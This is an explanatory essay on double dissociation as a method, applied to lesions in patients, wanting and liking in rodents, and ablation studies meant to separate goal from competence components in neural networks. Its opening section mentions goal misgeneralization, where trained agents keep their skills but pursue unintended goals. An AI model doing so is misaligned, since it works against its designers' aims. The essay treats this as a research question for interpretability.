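# Double dissociation as a test for separate goal and competence circuits in neural networks

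## What a double dissociation is and how it would separate goals from competence

A double dissociation is a pattern of evidence that neuropsychologists use to argue that two mental functions depend on different parts of the brain. They study patients with lesions, which are areas of brain damage from a stroke, a head wound or surgery, and infer what the damaged part did from what the patient can no longer do. A double dissociation occurs when one lesion impairs function A but spares function B, and another lesion impairs B but spares A. In the standard example, damage to Broca's area disrupts speaking more than understanding, and damage to Wernicke's area disrupts understanding more than speaking. Caplan (2018), in *Double Dissociation*, warns that this example is simplified, but it still illustrates the pattern.

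The same procedure works on an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from many numerical weights adjusted during training. Researchers can disable a chosen part of the network and run the tests again. The two functions here are what the network pursues and what it is able to do. If separate parts of the network handle them, damaging one part should leave a skilled agent with a different goal or none, and damaging the other should leave an agent that has its old goal but can't reach it. If the same parts handle both functions, no damage will affect only one. The difference matters in AI safety because trained agents sometimes keep their skills in new conditions but pursue something their designers did not intend, which is called goal misgeneralization.

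### Why one dissociation is weak evidence

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, in a review of the effects of temporal lobe lesions. These lesions impair visual discrimination, and Teuber wanted to know whether the impairment was specific to vision. Suppose a patient with a temporal lesion can no longer tell shapes apart by sight but can still do it by touch. This is a single dissociation, in which one lesion impairs function A and spares function B. Teuber saw that visual discrimination might just be the more fragile of two abilities that share a region. Tim Shallice's 1988 book, *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, gives a plainer example of a patient who reads common words but fails on rare ones. Rare words are harder, so this pattern doesn't show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words.

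A second lesion with the reverse effect removes that explanation. If touch survived the temporal lesion only because touch is easier, no other lesion should abolish touch and leave vision alone. Martin Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010), a philosopher's account of the method, applies this reasoning to memory. Surgeons had removed parts of both medial temporal lobes from a patient known as HM, who afterwards could not commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat six digits in order. The leading model of the 1960s could explain HM. It held that new material reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needed everything short-term memory needed plus something further, which HM had lost. A later patient, KF, had damage to the left parietal lobe and could recall only the first of two digits, yet his long-term learning was normal. A model with a single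 route into long-term memory could not explain both patients.

A double dissociation does not logically guarantee that two abilities depend on separate parts, as the neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968, so Teuber overstated the case when he treated it as what "conclusive proof" required. In 1989 Weiskrantz called the argument pragmatic but still valuable. Davies treats it as an inference to the best explanation: separate parts explain the pattern better than the available rival explanations do, though someone can always propose a new rival. Shallice's stricter definition requires patient 1 to do better than patient 2 at task A, and patient 2 to do better than patient 1 at task B. If the definition required only that patient 1 do better at task A than at task B and that patient 2 do the opposite, mild and severe damage to one shared system could meet it, which is a case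 of what Shallice called a resource artefact.

A double dissociation supports the conclusion that a system is modular, meaning that its parts do different jobs and can be damaged separately. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used a stricter definition, in which modules are also innate, hard-wired and closed to most information from elsewhere in the mind. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023) recount in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* that Shallice found this too rigid and settled for subsystems that can work, perhaps less efficiently, without each other's help. The looser definition suits trained networks, because nothing in them is innate and most parts receive information from many others.

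### Goals, competence and the ablation of network parts

A goal component is the part of a system that determines which outcome the system pursues, and a competence component is a part that lets it reach whichever outcome it pursues. A car's satellite navigation unit contains both. The destination field holds an address, and the map and route-finding program turn any address into directions. An error in the address sends the driver by an excellent route to the wrong house, while an error in the map gets the driver lost on the way to the right one. Engineers built the unit with a separate destination field, but training a neural network produces no labelled fields, so we need experiments to find out whether a network contains anything similar.

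The experiment is an ablation, the equivalent of a lesion in an artificial network. Researchers remove or overwrite chosen weights or activations, which are the values that parts of the network output while processing an input. Overwriting requires a replacement value, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has no null value to represent a component's absence. Three replacements are common.

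Zero ablation, the simplest choice, replaces a component's output with zeros. But a component that normally outputs values around 7 may never have output a zero in training, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state.

Mean ablation replaces the component's value with its average over some set of inputs. This usually keeps activations in the rest of the network closer to their normal range.

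Resampling, also called activation patching or counterfactual ablation, replaces the component's value with the one it had on a different input. For example, a researcher might record one activation while a maze-playing agent runs with a coin on the left, then paste it into a run with the coin on the right.

The choice of replacement values can determine the result. *Through the Looking Glass* reports a test that kept only the components thought to produce a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. Zeroing made the kept components look more capable of producing the prediction on their own than they were, because it also removed parts of the network that had been counteracting the prediction.

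Mean ablation and resampling can miss a component that encodes a goal. They delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve whatever stays constant, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives an example from language models. Swapping activations between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden reveals components that distinguish the two people, but misses components that register that the answer is a political leader. Suppose an agent pursues coins in every level it plays. The activation that encodes "coin" as the target may be the same in every level, in which case replacing it with its mean or with a sample from another level changes nothing. A researcher could then conclude that the component does nothing when it holds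 the goal. Detecting it requires either inputs on which the goal differs or zero ablation, with all its side effects.

Researchers must also decide what counts as a part. Networks often spread a function over many neurons, each of which serves other functions too, so a better unit than the single neuron may be a direction (one axis in the space of the network's activations) or a subspace (a set of such axes). Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define a double dissociation as neuropsychologists do, with ablations in place of brain damage, and score its strength with an index. For one pair of tasks, in networks of a type that earlier work had judged non-modular, the index was 0.00 when they ablated neurons and 0.47 when they ablated subspaces. A failure to find a double dissociation may therefore only mean that the researchers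 ablated the wrong kind of unit.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has learned through training to fetch coins. In the goal test, the agent stands between a coin and a gem 100 times, and its score is how many times it goes to the coin. In the skill test, it faces 100 mazes, each with a target the experimenter assigns, and its score is how many targets it reaches. The scores below are invented.

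| Agent (invented scores) | Goal test | Skill test |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90 | 90 |
| After lesion 1 | 50 | 88 |
| After lesion 2 | 88 | 45 |

Lesion 1 lowers the agent's score by 40 points on the goal test and 2 on the skill test. This result alone could mean that choosing the coin is the more delicate task, so any damage would affect it first. That explanation does not predict the effect of lesion 2, which lowers the score by 45 points on the skill test and 2 on the goal test. The scores also cross in the way Shallice required. The agent scores higher with lesion 2 on the goal test (88 to 50) and higher with lesion 1 on the skill test (88 to 45).

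The score of 50 after lesion 1 is what an agent would get by choosing at random between the two outcomes, so the lesion seems to have abolished the preference for coins without creating a new one. A score of 10 would have meant that the agent reliably went for the gem. Either result would count as damage to a goal component, but only the second would show an agent competently pursuing a different goal.

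### Testing a goal without testing skill

The goal score of 88 after lesion 2 needs explaining, because the agent with that lesion reaches fewer than half of its targets in the mazes. If the coin in the goal test had been at the far end of such a maze, the agent would have missed it about as often, and its goal score would have fallen along with its skill score even though its goal had not changed. A goal shows only through competent action, so any lesion of a competence component may look like a lesion of both goal and competence. Sight and touch do not raise this problem, because a patient can feel a shape without seeing it.

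A dispute about human patients shows how easily inability can be mistaken for a preference. Walitt and colleagues (2024) gave 15 patients with chronic fatigue syndrome following an infection, and 16 healthy volunteers, repeated choices between an easy task and a hard one that could earn a reward. The easy task was 30 button presses in 7 seconds with the index finger of the dominant hand, and the hard task was 98 presses in 21 seconds with the little finger of the other hand. The patients chose the hard task less often, and Walitt and colleagues concluded that the illness alters "effort preference". In *Unwilling or unable?*, Kirvin-Quamme, Kirke and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and found that patients had completed only 65% of the hard tasks they chose, compared with 96% for the volunteers. Seven of the patients did worse than any volunteer. Both groups completed nearly 100% of the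 easy tasks. People who expect to fail at the hard task have good reason to avoid it, however much they want the reward.

The usual way to keep ability from distorting a test of motivation is to adjust the task to each person, for instance by setting the target at 85% of the person's fastest pressing rate. But as Kirvin-Quamme and colleagues acknowledge, someone unwilling to make an effort may also press slowly during the calibration, so motivation can distort the measure of ability. Their own interpretation rests partly on a separate questionnaire about physical function, on which the patients averaged 29 out of 100 and the volunteers 98.

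A goal test therefore has to offer outcomes that are equally easy to reach, and easy enough that even a clumsy agent can reach either. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had a language model steer through a small grid to a goal square by either of two equally short paths. One path had a key on it that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An indifferent agent would do so in about half, unless something else about the layout favoured that path, so Arghal and colleagues also ran a matched grid without the key. In a different layout, without the two balanced paths, the model took an equally useless key in only 17% of runs, so the apparent strength of a preference depends a great deal on how the test arranges the options.

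A skill test, by contrast, must assign the target, so that an agent with an altered goal does not fail merely by pursuing a different one. Even then, an agent can score poorly because it does not apply a skill it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's capabilities towards a given goal. It measures those capabilities separately on subtasks and finds that most models do not use them fully. Short subtasks that leave the agent few choices are therefore a safer measure of skill.

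If lesion 1 destroyed the part of the network that stores targets, the agent can't store a new target the experimenter assigns, and its skill score will collapse even though every skill is intact. In the navigation unit, typing a new address is useless if the destination field is broken, so a mechanic would have to send coordinates directly to the route-finder. The experimenter may likewise need to deliver the target to the network in a way that bypasses the damage.

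### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

Even perfect tests would leave a deeper problem, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set out in general form. They describe an agent with three objects. The policy π is a complete list of what the agent does in every situation. The reward function R assigns each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, for how much the agent values it. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it carries all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. An observer sees only the policy, and wants to recover the planner and the reward from

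π = p(R).

In the terms used here, R corresponds to the goal and p to competence. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p, which does with each reward what p would do with the negative of that reward: (−p)(R) = p(−R). Now give the opposite planner the opposite reward. The two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

So an agent that is rewarded for coins and plans to maximize its reward behaves exactly like an agent that is penalized for coins and plans to minimize its reward. Other pairs of planner and reward function also produce the policy π. For example, the planner could output π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere. Or the planner could always pick the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for the actions the agent takes and 0 for all others. Further observation can't distinguish these pairs, because the argument already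 assumes the observer knows the full policy.

Preferring simple hypotheses gives little reason to reject the perverse agent. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates an object. Inserting two minus signs lengthens a program very little, so the perverse pair is about as simple as the sensible one, at least in any reasonable programming language. This argument does not depend on their further claim that the degenerate pairs are simpler than any pair a human would accept as sensible. That claim is weaker because it rests on qualitative considerations about how intricate human biases are, and they label it a conjecture.

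An assumption about the planner would help identify the reward. An observer who can assume that the agent acts optimally can determine its reward by watching it in enough different environments, a result by Amin and Singh that *General agents contain world models* (2025) restates. But this assumption suits a lesion study very poorly, because the purpose of lesion 2 is to make the agent act badly.

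### What lesions add

At first sight, lesions do not make goals any easier to separate from competence, because a damaged network also yields only behaviour, and each row of the table is just another policy. A critic could still say that all three agents have a reward of zero everywhere and three different planners that ignore it. On that account, there was never a goal for a lesion to change, and the double dissociation is between two kinds of incompetence.

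The critic's freedom comes from choosing a new planner and a new reward for every row. Lesion evidence becomes informative once researchers assume that the planner and the reward each depend on a definite part of the network, and that a lesion to one part leaves the other working as before. Neuropsychologists rely on a similar assumption about brains, that damage can remove components but cannot add new ones. Davies cites Max Coltheart's name for it, subtractivity. If lesion 1 damages the reward and lesion 2 damages the planner, the three rows are p(R), p(R′) and p′(R), where R′ and p′ are the damaged versions. The same p now has to account for the first two rows, and the same R for the first and third. A planner that ignores its reward cannot do this, because damage to the reward would then have left behaviour unchanged, and lesion 1 changed it. The planner that takes immediate reward can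 still fit, but only if its damaged version works at close range and fails in mazes, with all the agent's knowledge of mazes stored in the "reward".

The minus signs survive even this. Reverse the planners and the rewards throughout, and every row comes out as before:

(−p)(−R) = p(R), (−p)(−R′) = p(R′), (−p′)(−R) = p′(R).

No number of lesions of this kind will show whether the agent is pursuing a goal of collecting coins or acting against a goal of avoiding them. In both cases, one part of the network holds the reward and another does the planning, so a double dissociation can still provide evidence about whether goal and competence are separate without settling what the goal is.

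Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that looking inside an agent can help. In their example, a poker player, Alice, has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money, or she may want to please Bob by losing, having judged from his confident play that he holds the winning cards. She calls either way, but the algorithms differ. One estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good, while the other estimates them from Bob's manner and calls if they are bad. Reading the code would show which one she uses, but only if a variable labelled as an estimate from the cards really is one. A lesion avoids relying on labels, because disabling the part that reads the cards would disrupt the money-seeking algorithm and leave the other intact. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states more generally that internal evidence can separate two hypotheses that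 predict the same behaviour if they imply different internal computations.

The assumption about parts can fail, however. After an ablation, other components in a language model often seem to compensate, which appears to violate subtractivity. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied this in four models that had to judge statements true or false, and gradually reduced the main signal instead of deleting it. Of 81 directions downstream of the signal, 68 responded in proportion to how much of it was missing. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights, which oppose the signal in the intact model and oppose it less as it weakens. Nothing new had become active, so subtractivity technically holds. But the score after a lesion then reflects the damage minus the effect of this reduced opposition, so a goal test score that stays at 88 may hide a real loss.

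Even full access to a network does not guarantee a unique account of its parts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough to list every candidate explanation and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one algorithm could match different subspaces of the same network. If a researcher labels one subspace "goal" and another "competence", other labellings may fit the same scores. To choose between them, the researcher needs further lesions for which the labellings predict different results.

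## Wanting and liking in rats and mice

Until the late 1980s, most neuroscientists assumed that animals pursue a food because they enjoy it, and therefore that a lesion that ended the pursuit had also ended the enjoyment. The psychologist Kent Berridge shared this assumption, and in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) he recalls his surprise when experiments on rats contradicted it. He calls the drive to obtain a reward "wanting" and the pleasure reaction on receiving it "liking". Both terms refer to brain processes that can occur without conscious desire or pleasure.

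Wanting and liking both belong to motivation, so separating them would show that motivation has parts, not that it is separate from competence. But part of the work by Berridge and his colleagues does bear on goals and competence. Their rats had stopped eating, which a rat will also do if it can't walk or chew. To argue that the rats had lost wanting, they had to show that the rats could still move.

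### Measuring liking in a rat

How much an animal eats doesn't show why it eats that much. Grill (2014), in *Ingestive Classics*, recalls that he and Ralph Norgren wanted to study rats with brain damage so extensive that they no longer approached food. In the mid-1970s they used a procedure now called the taste reactivity test, in which they delivered tiny amounts of liquid through a tube fitted into the rat's mouth and filmed its face. Sugar made healthy rats lick and swallow, while bitter quinine set off a different series of movements that cleared the liquid from the mouth.

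In the taste reactivity test that Berridge and Robinson (1998) describe in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, a pump delivers 1 ml of solution over a minute while a camera films the rat's mouth in a mirror under a transparent floor. An observer then watches the tape in slow motion, sometimes frame by frame, and counts the movements.

| Reaction | Movements |
|---|---|
| Positive (liking) | Rhythmic tongue protrusions, sideways tongue protrusions, paw licks |
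| Aversive (disgust) | Gapes, chin rubs, face washing, forelimb flails, paw treading, locomotion |
| Neutral | Rhythmic mouth movements, letting the liquid drip out, ordinary grooming sequences |

Some movements come in long bouts and would dominate the score if the observer counted every repetition. Rhythmic tongue protrusions therefore score one point for every two seconds, and paw licks one point for every five. A rat that protrudes its tongue rhythmically for four seconds, licks its paws for ten and puts its tongue out sideways once has a liking score of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

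Berridge and Robinson argue that this score measures liking, though they don't claim that it measures subjective experience. Their argument rests largely on parallels with people. Hunger makes sweet things more pleasant to humans and increases rats' positive reactions to them, and babies make distinct faces at sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born. Critics have proposed simpler interpretations. Roy Wise, who had developed the theory that dopamine produces pleasure, argued that the test shows only whether an animal accepts or rejects food. Nader and colleagues argued that it reflects what the food tastes like, and that a rat that gapes at sugar after an illness may be having something like an illusion of bitterness. Berridge and Robinson reply that people who develop an aversion to a sweet food say it still tastes sweet but has become unpleasant.

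Grill describes an experiment that counts against Wise's reading. He and his colleagues gave rats a new sugar taste and followed it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, or with lactose, which upsets the lower gut, or with a foot shock. All three groups later avoided the sugar to the same degree, but only the rats given lithium chloride reacted to it with disgust. The other rats' faces still responded to the taste as if it were pleasant.

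Grill and Norgren also found that rats whose forebrain they had disconnected from the brainstem reacted the same way as intact rats. The brainstem can evidently produce these movements as reflexes, so a normal score does not prove that the rest of the brain is evaluating the taste normally. A lesion that cut the forebrain off from the brainstem could abolish the animal's enjoyment without changing its facial reactions.

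### Rats without dopamine

Dopamine is a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release into several forebrain regions, including the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum. To test whether it produces pleasure, Berridge, Venier and Robinson (1989), in *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia*, injected rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. The rats stopped eating and drinking. If dopamine produces pleasure, their reactions to tastes should have shifted from liking towards disgust. Another theory was that dopamine helps stimuli of any kind to trigger movement, and in that case the rats should have made fewer reactions of both kinds. Contrary to both predictions, their reactions to sweet, sour and bitter tastes stayed essentially normal.

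Berridge and Robinson later criticized this experiment themselves. The rats had lost 85% of their dopamine on average, but some researchers believed that the lesion has its full effect only above 90% or 95%, and nobody had measured the loss in the accumbens. For the 1998 study they therefore gave the toxin to 28 more rats, at a point where the fibres to both regions run close together. Two rats died and four began to eat again within a week. Twelve of the others refused all food until the taste tests ended, 17 days after surgery. Berridge and Robinson kept these twelve alive by tube feeding and analysed only them.

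| Rats in the 1998 study | Number | Dopamine lost, neostriatum | Dopamine lost, accumbens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that refused food throughout | 12 | 90% | 74% |
| The most depleted in the neostriatum | 8 of the 12 | 98.8% | 85% |
| The most depleted in both regions | 3 of the 8 | 99.8% | 99.0% |

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats from this work that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in both regions. The 1998 paper identifies only three such rats.

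The twelve rats made as many positive reactions to sugar as ten control rats, and they responded more to a strong solution than to a weak one. The eight in the middle row averaged 5.9 positive reactions, against 3.3 for the controls. Groups this small could hide a modest loss of pleasure, and three rats alone are weak evidence, but the one clear difference was the opposite of what the pleasure theory predicts.

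Berridge and Robinson then tested whether the forebrain still influenced the rats' facial reactions to taste. They gave eight of the dopamine-depleted rats and seven controls a new sweet taste three times, each time followed by lithium chloride. Earlier work had shown that rats without a working forebrain never learn to react to such a taste with disgust. The dopamine-depleted rats learned it as well as the controls, so their forebrains were still influencing their facial reactions. One of the three most depleted rats continued to make positive reactions, though aversive reactions increased in all three. Berridge and Robinson predicted that these rats could also learn to like a taste, but did not test this.

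Finally, they gave the rats diazepam, a sedative that makes healthy rats react more positively to sugar. It had the same effect in the dopamine-depleted rats. In the three most depleted rats, the average liking score rose from 4.65 to 14.3, although the increase was not statistically significant with so few animals.

### Raising dopamine

These results are a single dissociation because a lesion abolishes wanting but spares liking. As with any single dissociation, the impaired function, here wanting, could simply be more fragile, so Berridge's laboratory at the University of Michigan also tried the opposite manipulation.

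In one experiment the researchers compared 12 ordinary mice with 12 mutants that had a tenth of the usual amount of the protein that clears away released dopamine. The mutants had about 70% more dopamine outside their cells and ate 21% more chow. The researchers trained all the mice to run down an alley to a piece of sweet breakfast cereal. During training the mutants paused an average of 1.3 times per trial and turned back 2.5 times, while the ordinary mice paused 15.2 times and turned back 12.5 times. But when the mice drank sugar solutions of three strengths, the mutants made no more positive reactions than the ordinary mice, and at the highest strength they made fewer.

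Faster learning could also explain the mutants' advantage in the alley. Both groups were equally slow at the start and equally fast at the end, so the mutants were faster only while the mice were still learning the task. The researchers did not resolve this question.

An experiment on rats avoids the problem, because the animals had finished learning before the researchers changed their dopamine levels. The rats had learned to press one of two levers for sugar and, separately, that a light meant free sugar was coming. The researchers then stopped supplying sugar and injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into the accumbens. When the light came on, eight rats pressed the sugar lever at up to nearly four times their baseline rate, and slowed down again when it went off. A light with no connection to sugar had no such effect in another eight rats. In a separate group of 11, the same doses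 did not increase positive reactions to a mixture of sugar and quinine, and if anything reduced them.

Berridge and Elliot Valenstein had found something similar when they used an electrode to stimulate the lateral hypothalamus, which activates dopamine neurons among others. Rats ate avidly while the current was on, but their reactions to the food were no more positive and sometimes showed more disgust.

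Changes in dopamine raise or lower wanting but leave liking roughly unchanged. This is a single dissociation. A double dissociation also requires an intervention that changes liking but not wanting.

### Changing liking

The best candidates involve opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals. *Scientists Pinpoint Brain's Sweet Tooth* (2007), from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, summarizes work in which Susana Peciña and Berridge injected an opioid drug at many points in the accumbens of rats. At one site of about a cubic millimetre, the drug produced two to four times as many positive reactions to sugar as it did elsewhere in the same part of the accumbens. It also reduced negative reactions to a bitter taste by 25%. Berridge calls such a site a hedonic hotspot.

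But the drug made rats eat more at almost every point the researchers tried, inside or outside the hotspot. Inside the hotspot, it therefore raised both liking and wanting. Outside it, the rats ate more while liking stayed the same or fell, which is another case of wanting increasing without liking.

Lesion studies give similar results. Rats with lesions in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the accumbens, react to sweet food with disgust, so the lesion abolishes liking. They also stop eating.

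All of these results fit a simple model in which wanting depends on both liking and dopamine. Removing dopamine would then abolish only wanting, while removing liking would abolish both. The 1960s account of memory that could explain the patient HM but not KF had the same form. An animal that no longer enjoyed sugar normally but worked for it as hard as ever would refute this model.

In 2009, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested rats with naloxone, a drug that temporarily blocks opioid receptors. They first made the rats hungrier, which normally makes sugar both more palatable and more worth working for. They judged palatability from how the rats licked. Later, after the drug had worn off, they counted how often the rats pressed a lever that had earlier delivered sugar. Naloxone in the accumbens or the ventral pallidum blocked the rise in palatability but did not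 affect the later pressing. Naloxone in the basolateral amygdala reduced the later pressing but did not affect the rise in palatability.

That is a double dissociation, and the simple model can't explain it. It doesn't give us the missing half of a double dissociation for dopamine, though, because it involves a different type of wanting. The rats in Los Angeles pressed according to what they had learned sugar was worth when hungry, whereas amphetamine strengthened a brief urge triggered by a light. Berridge usually means this kind of urge by "wanting", and the evidence that liking can change separately from it is weaker. Diazepam raised liking in rats without dopamine, but those rats had no wanting left, so the result doesn't show whether diazepam would otherwise have raised wanting too.

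### Could the rats still act?

Dopamine neurons also die in Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement. Berridge and Robinson accept that the toxin impairs movement in rats too. If the rats starved because they couldn't eat, the lesion damaged a competence component and has nothing to do with wanting.

Several observations count against this. Taste reactions involve the tongue, jaws and forepaws, and the rats without dopamine performed them normally. Other researchers have found that such rats make at least as many paw strokes and body licks as healthy rats when they groom. The experiments that raised dopamine also controlled for movement. Excluding pauses and reversals, the mutant mice ran no faster than the ordinary ones. In the amphetamine experiment, the second lever never delivered anything, and the light did not make the rats press it more. If the extra dopamine had merely made the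 animals more active, the mice should have run faster and the rats should have pressed both levers more.

These controls rule out paralysis and general weakness as the whole explanation, but they are less effective against the suggestion that the rats can't start an action. A rat has to start moving to eat from a dish, whereas it only has to respond when sugar runs into its mouth. Berridge and Robinson describe an experiment on rat pups that shows how hard it is to distinguish a loss of wanting from a problem with starting actions. Drugs that block dopamine did not reduce the amount of sugar solution the pups swallowed from a tube in the mouth, but did reduce their intake when they lay in the solution and had to lower their heads to lap it up. Berridge and Robinson conclude that each new bout of lapping requires a new moment of wanting. However, a defect in starting movements would produce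 the same result, because each bout also requires a new movement.

*Dopamine in the Brain*, a review of dopamine's part in reward and addiction, describes an experiment on mice bred to make no dopamine. Researchers gave the mice caffeine, which made them active by a route that does not involve dopamine, and trained them to find food in a T-shaped maze. On a later day the researchers restored dopamine with the drug L-dopa, and the mice knew where the food was. The mice had therefore acquired a competence without dopamine. But L-dopa would have restored both the desire for food and the ability to start moving towards it, so the experiment separates learning from dopamine but does not separate wanting from movement.

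John Salamone's work suggests a third possibility, that dopamine governs how much effort an animal will make. *Putting desire on a budget*, a review of dopamine and energy use, reports his finding that changes in dopamine do not alter which food a rat prefers when both foods take little or no effort to get. When the preferred food takes work, more dopamine makes the rat work harder for it. On this account, a rat with less dopamine likes the same things in the same order but will do less work for them. The most severe lesions are hard to explain this way, because rats with those lesions starve even with food directly under their noses, where eating takes almost no effort. Salamone's account can explain this only if the lesion makes even lowering the head very effortful.

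Salamone's finding also limits conclusions about goals, because rats that lost dopamine did not start pursuing something else, and smaller changes in dopamine did not alter their choice between foods. If dopamine is part of motivation, it seems to set how strongly the rats pursue a target, and the target is probably selected elsewhere.

### Addiction and the step to humans

The distinction between wanting and liking has most influenced the study of addiction. Robinson and Berridge proposed the incentive-sensitization theory in 1993 and restated it in a later review. They argue that repeated, intermittent use of addictive drugs makes the dopamine system of susceptible people respond more strongly to the drugs and anything associated with them, and that the change can last for years. Because dopamine produces wanting but not liking, the urge to take the drug can grow while the pleasure stays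 the same or fades. This would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended and may crave a drug they no longer expect to enjoy much.

In one human study in the review, cocaine users could press either of two buttons, one for a very low dose of cocaine and the other for salt water. They said that both solutions were placebos and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In other studies, drugs that suppress dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted a reward but didn't change how pleasant they rated it. Patients with Parkinson's disease rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as healthy people do, even when the patients are too apathetic to seek them.

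*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) questions how widely the separation between wanting and liking applies. It argues that wanting normally follows the value of the reward, and that most exceptions come from artificial interference with dopamine or from disorders such as addiction. This is a weak objection to the lesion experiments, which use artificial damage deliberately to show which functions can be separated, but a better one to explaining everyday desires in the same way.

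Measurement in humans is a more serious weakness. Adults can fake or suppress facial expressions, so most studies ask them how much they enjoy something. To measure wanting without asking, some researchers time how quickly people choose between foods. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss*, a 2012 review, cautions that comparisons of obese and lean people on such measures cannot show whether stronger wanting caused the weight gain or followed from it.

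Ratings also capture conscious pleasure, which the taste reactivity test is not meant to measure. The cocaine users reported feeling nothing, but liking, as Berridge defines it, can occur without awareness. Their low dose may have produced some liking that they could not report, and no one has a human equivalent of the rat's tongue movements to check this.

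## Patients who can act but are not moved to, and the reverse

Researchers cannot ask a rat without dopamine to walk to its dish, so the rat experiments could not directly check whether the animals were able to walk there. Some human patients do almost nothing unprompted but will do most things when someone asks. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described the first of these patients in 1981. Neurologists call the condition auto-activation deficit, an extreme form of apathy, which is a loss of motivation that reduces purposeful behaviour. It usually follows damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the neostriatum and the globus pallidus.

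Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After small strokes in both caudate nuclei, he would sit motionless and silent in front of his neurologist until he was asked a question, which he would answer briefly and sensibly. When asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he said he had been thinking about nothing. His memory was intact, and he still taught occasionally. He said, "I do things just because I ought to." Habib also describes a 19-year-old woman who had been poisoned by carbon monoxide. She stayed on a village bench from morning until after sunset because her parents had left her there. On another day, she got sunburned on a beach because she did not move when the shade of her umbrella did.

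Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man with a tumour pressing on his basal ganglia who stopped mid-swim in his own pool and sank. He knew he was drowning and that a few kicks would bring him up, but he did not kick until he saw his daughter dive in after him. If his recollection is right, he understood the danger and had the skill to escape it, though measuring either would require an experiment.

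### Squeezing on instruction and squeezing for money

*Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) compared 13 patients with auto-activation deficit, all with damage to the striatum and pallidum on both sides, with 13 unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease, which also often involves apathy. Both groups squeezed a hand grip in two tasks. In the instructed task, they had to produce different levels of force on request. In the incentive task, they could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The study also measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating from arousal, to see whether the patients reacted emotionally to the money.

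| Measure | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Force on instruction | Skill | No difference between the groups |
| Force for money | Goal | Only the Parkinson's patients varied their force with the sum |
| Skin response to money | Emotional reaction to the reward | No difference between the groups |

Both tasks use the same movement, so weak muscles or poor hand control should affect both. The instructed task gives patients a target force, as a skill test must. In the incentive task, patients have to work out from the money on offer how hard to squeeze, so it tests whether the reward motivates them. Winning more takes more force, so the outcomes are not equally easy to reach. The instructed task controls for this if its force levels were as high as those needed in the incentive task.

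"No difference" here means no difference from patients with Parkinson's disease. *Putaminal dopamine modulates movement motivation in Parkinson's disease* compared 21 early-stage, unmedicated patients with 26 healthy people and found that the patients gripped less hard for money, especially for small sums. Matching Parkinson's patients therefore doesn't show that performance is normal, and the comparison that found no difference had 13 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest loss of skill. The failure to respond to money is harder to dismiss, because the comparison group probably had a motivational problem too and still responded.

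*Dissociation of reward and effort sensitivity in methcathinone‐induced Parkinsonism* (Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues, 2017) studied people whose use of the drug methcathinone had damaged the globus pallidus and the substantia nigra, where many dopamine neurons lie. The patients decided whether various rewards were worth various efforts. They were less sensitive than normal to the size of the reward but normally sensitive to the effort. Their lesions differ from those in the grip study, but the result makes it less likely that the grip-study patients valued the money as much as ever and were more put off by the effort of squeezing, as in Salamone's account of rats with low dopamine.

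### Valuing a reward and acting on it

If the skin response measures how the patients valued the money, their lesions spared that valuation but broke its connection with movement, as Schmidt and colleagues conclude. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, a study of patients with frontotemporal dementia, also distinguishes failing to value a reward from failing to turn its value into action, and classes auto-activation deficit as the second. In the satellite navigation unit, the equivalent would be a faulty wire between a working destination field and a working route-finder.

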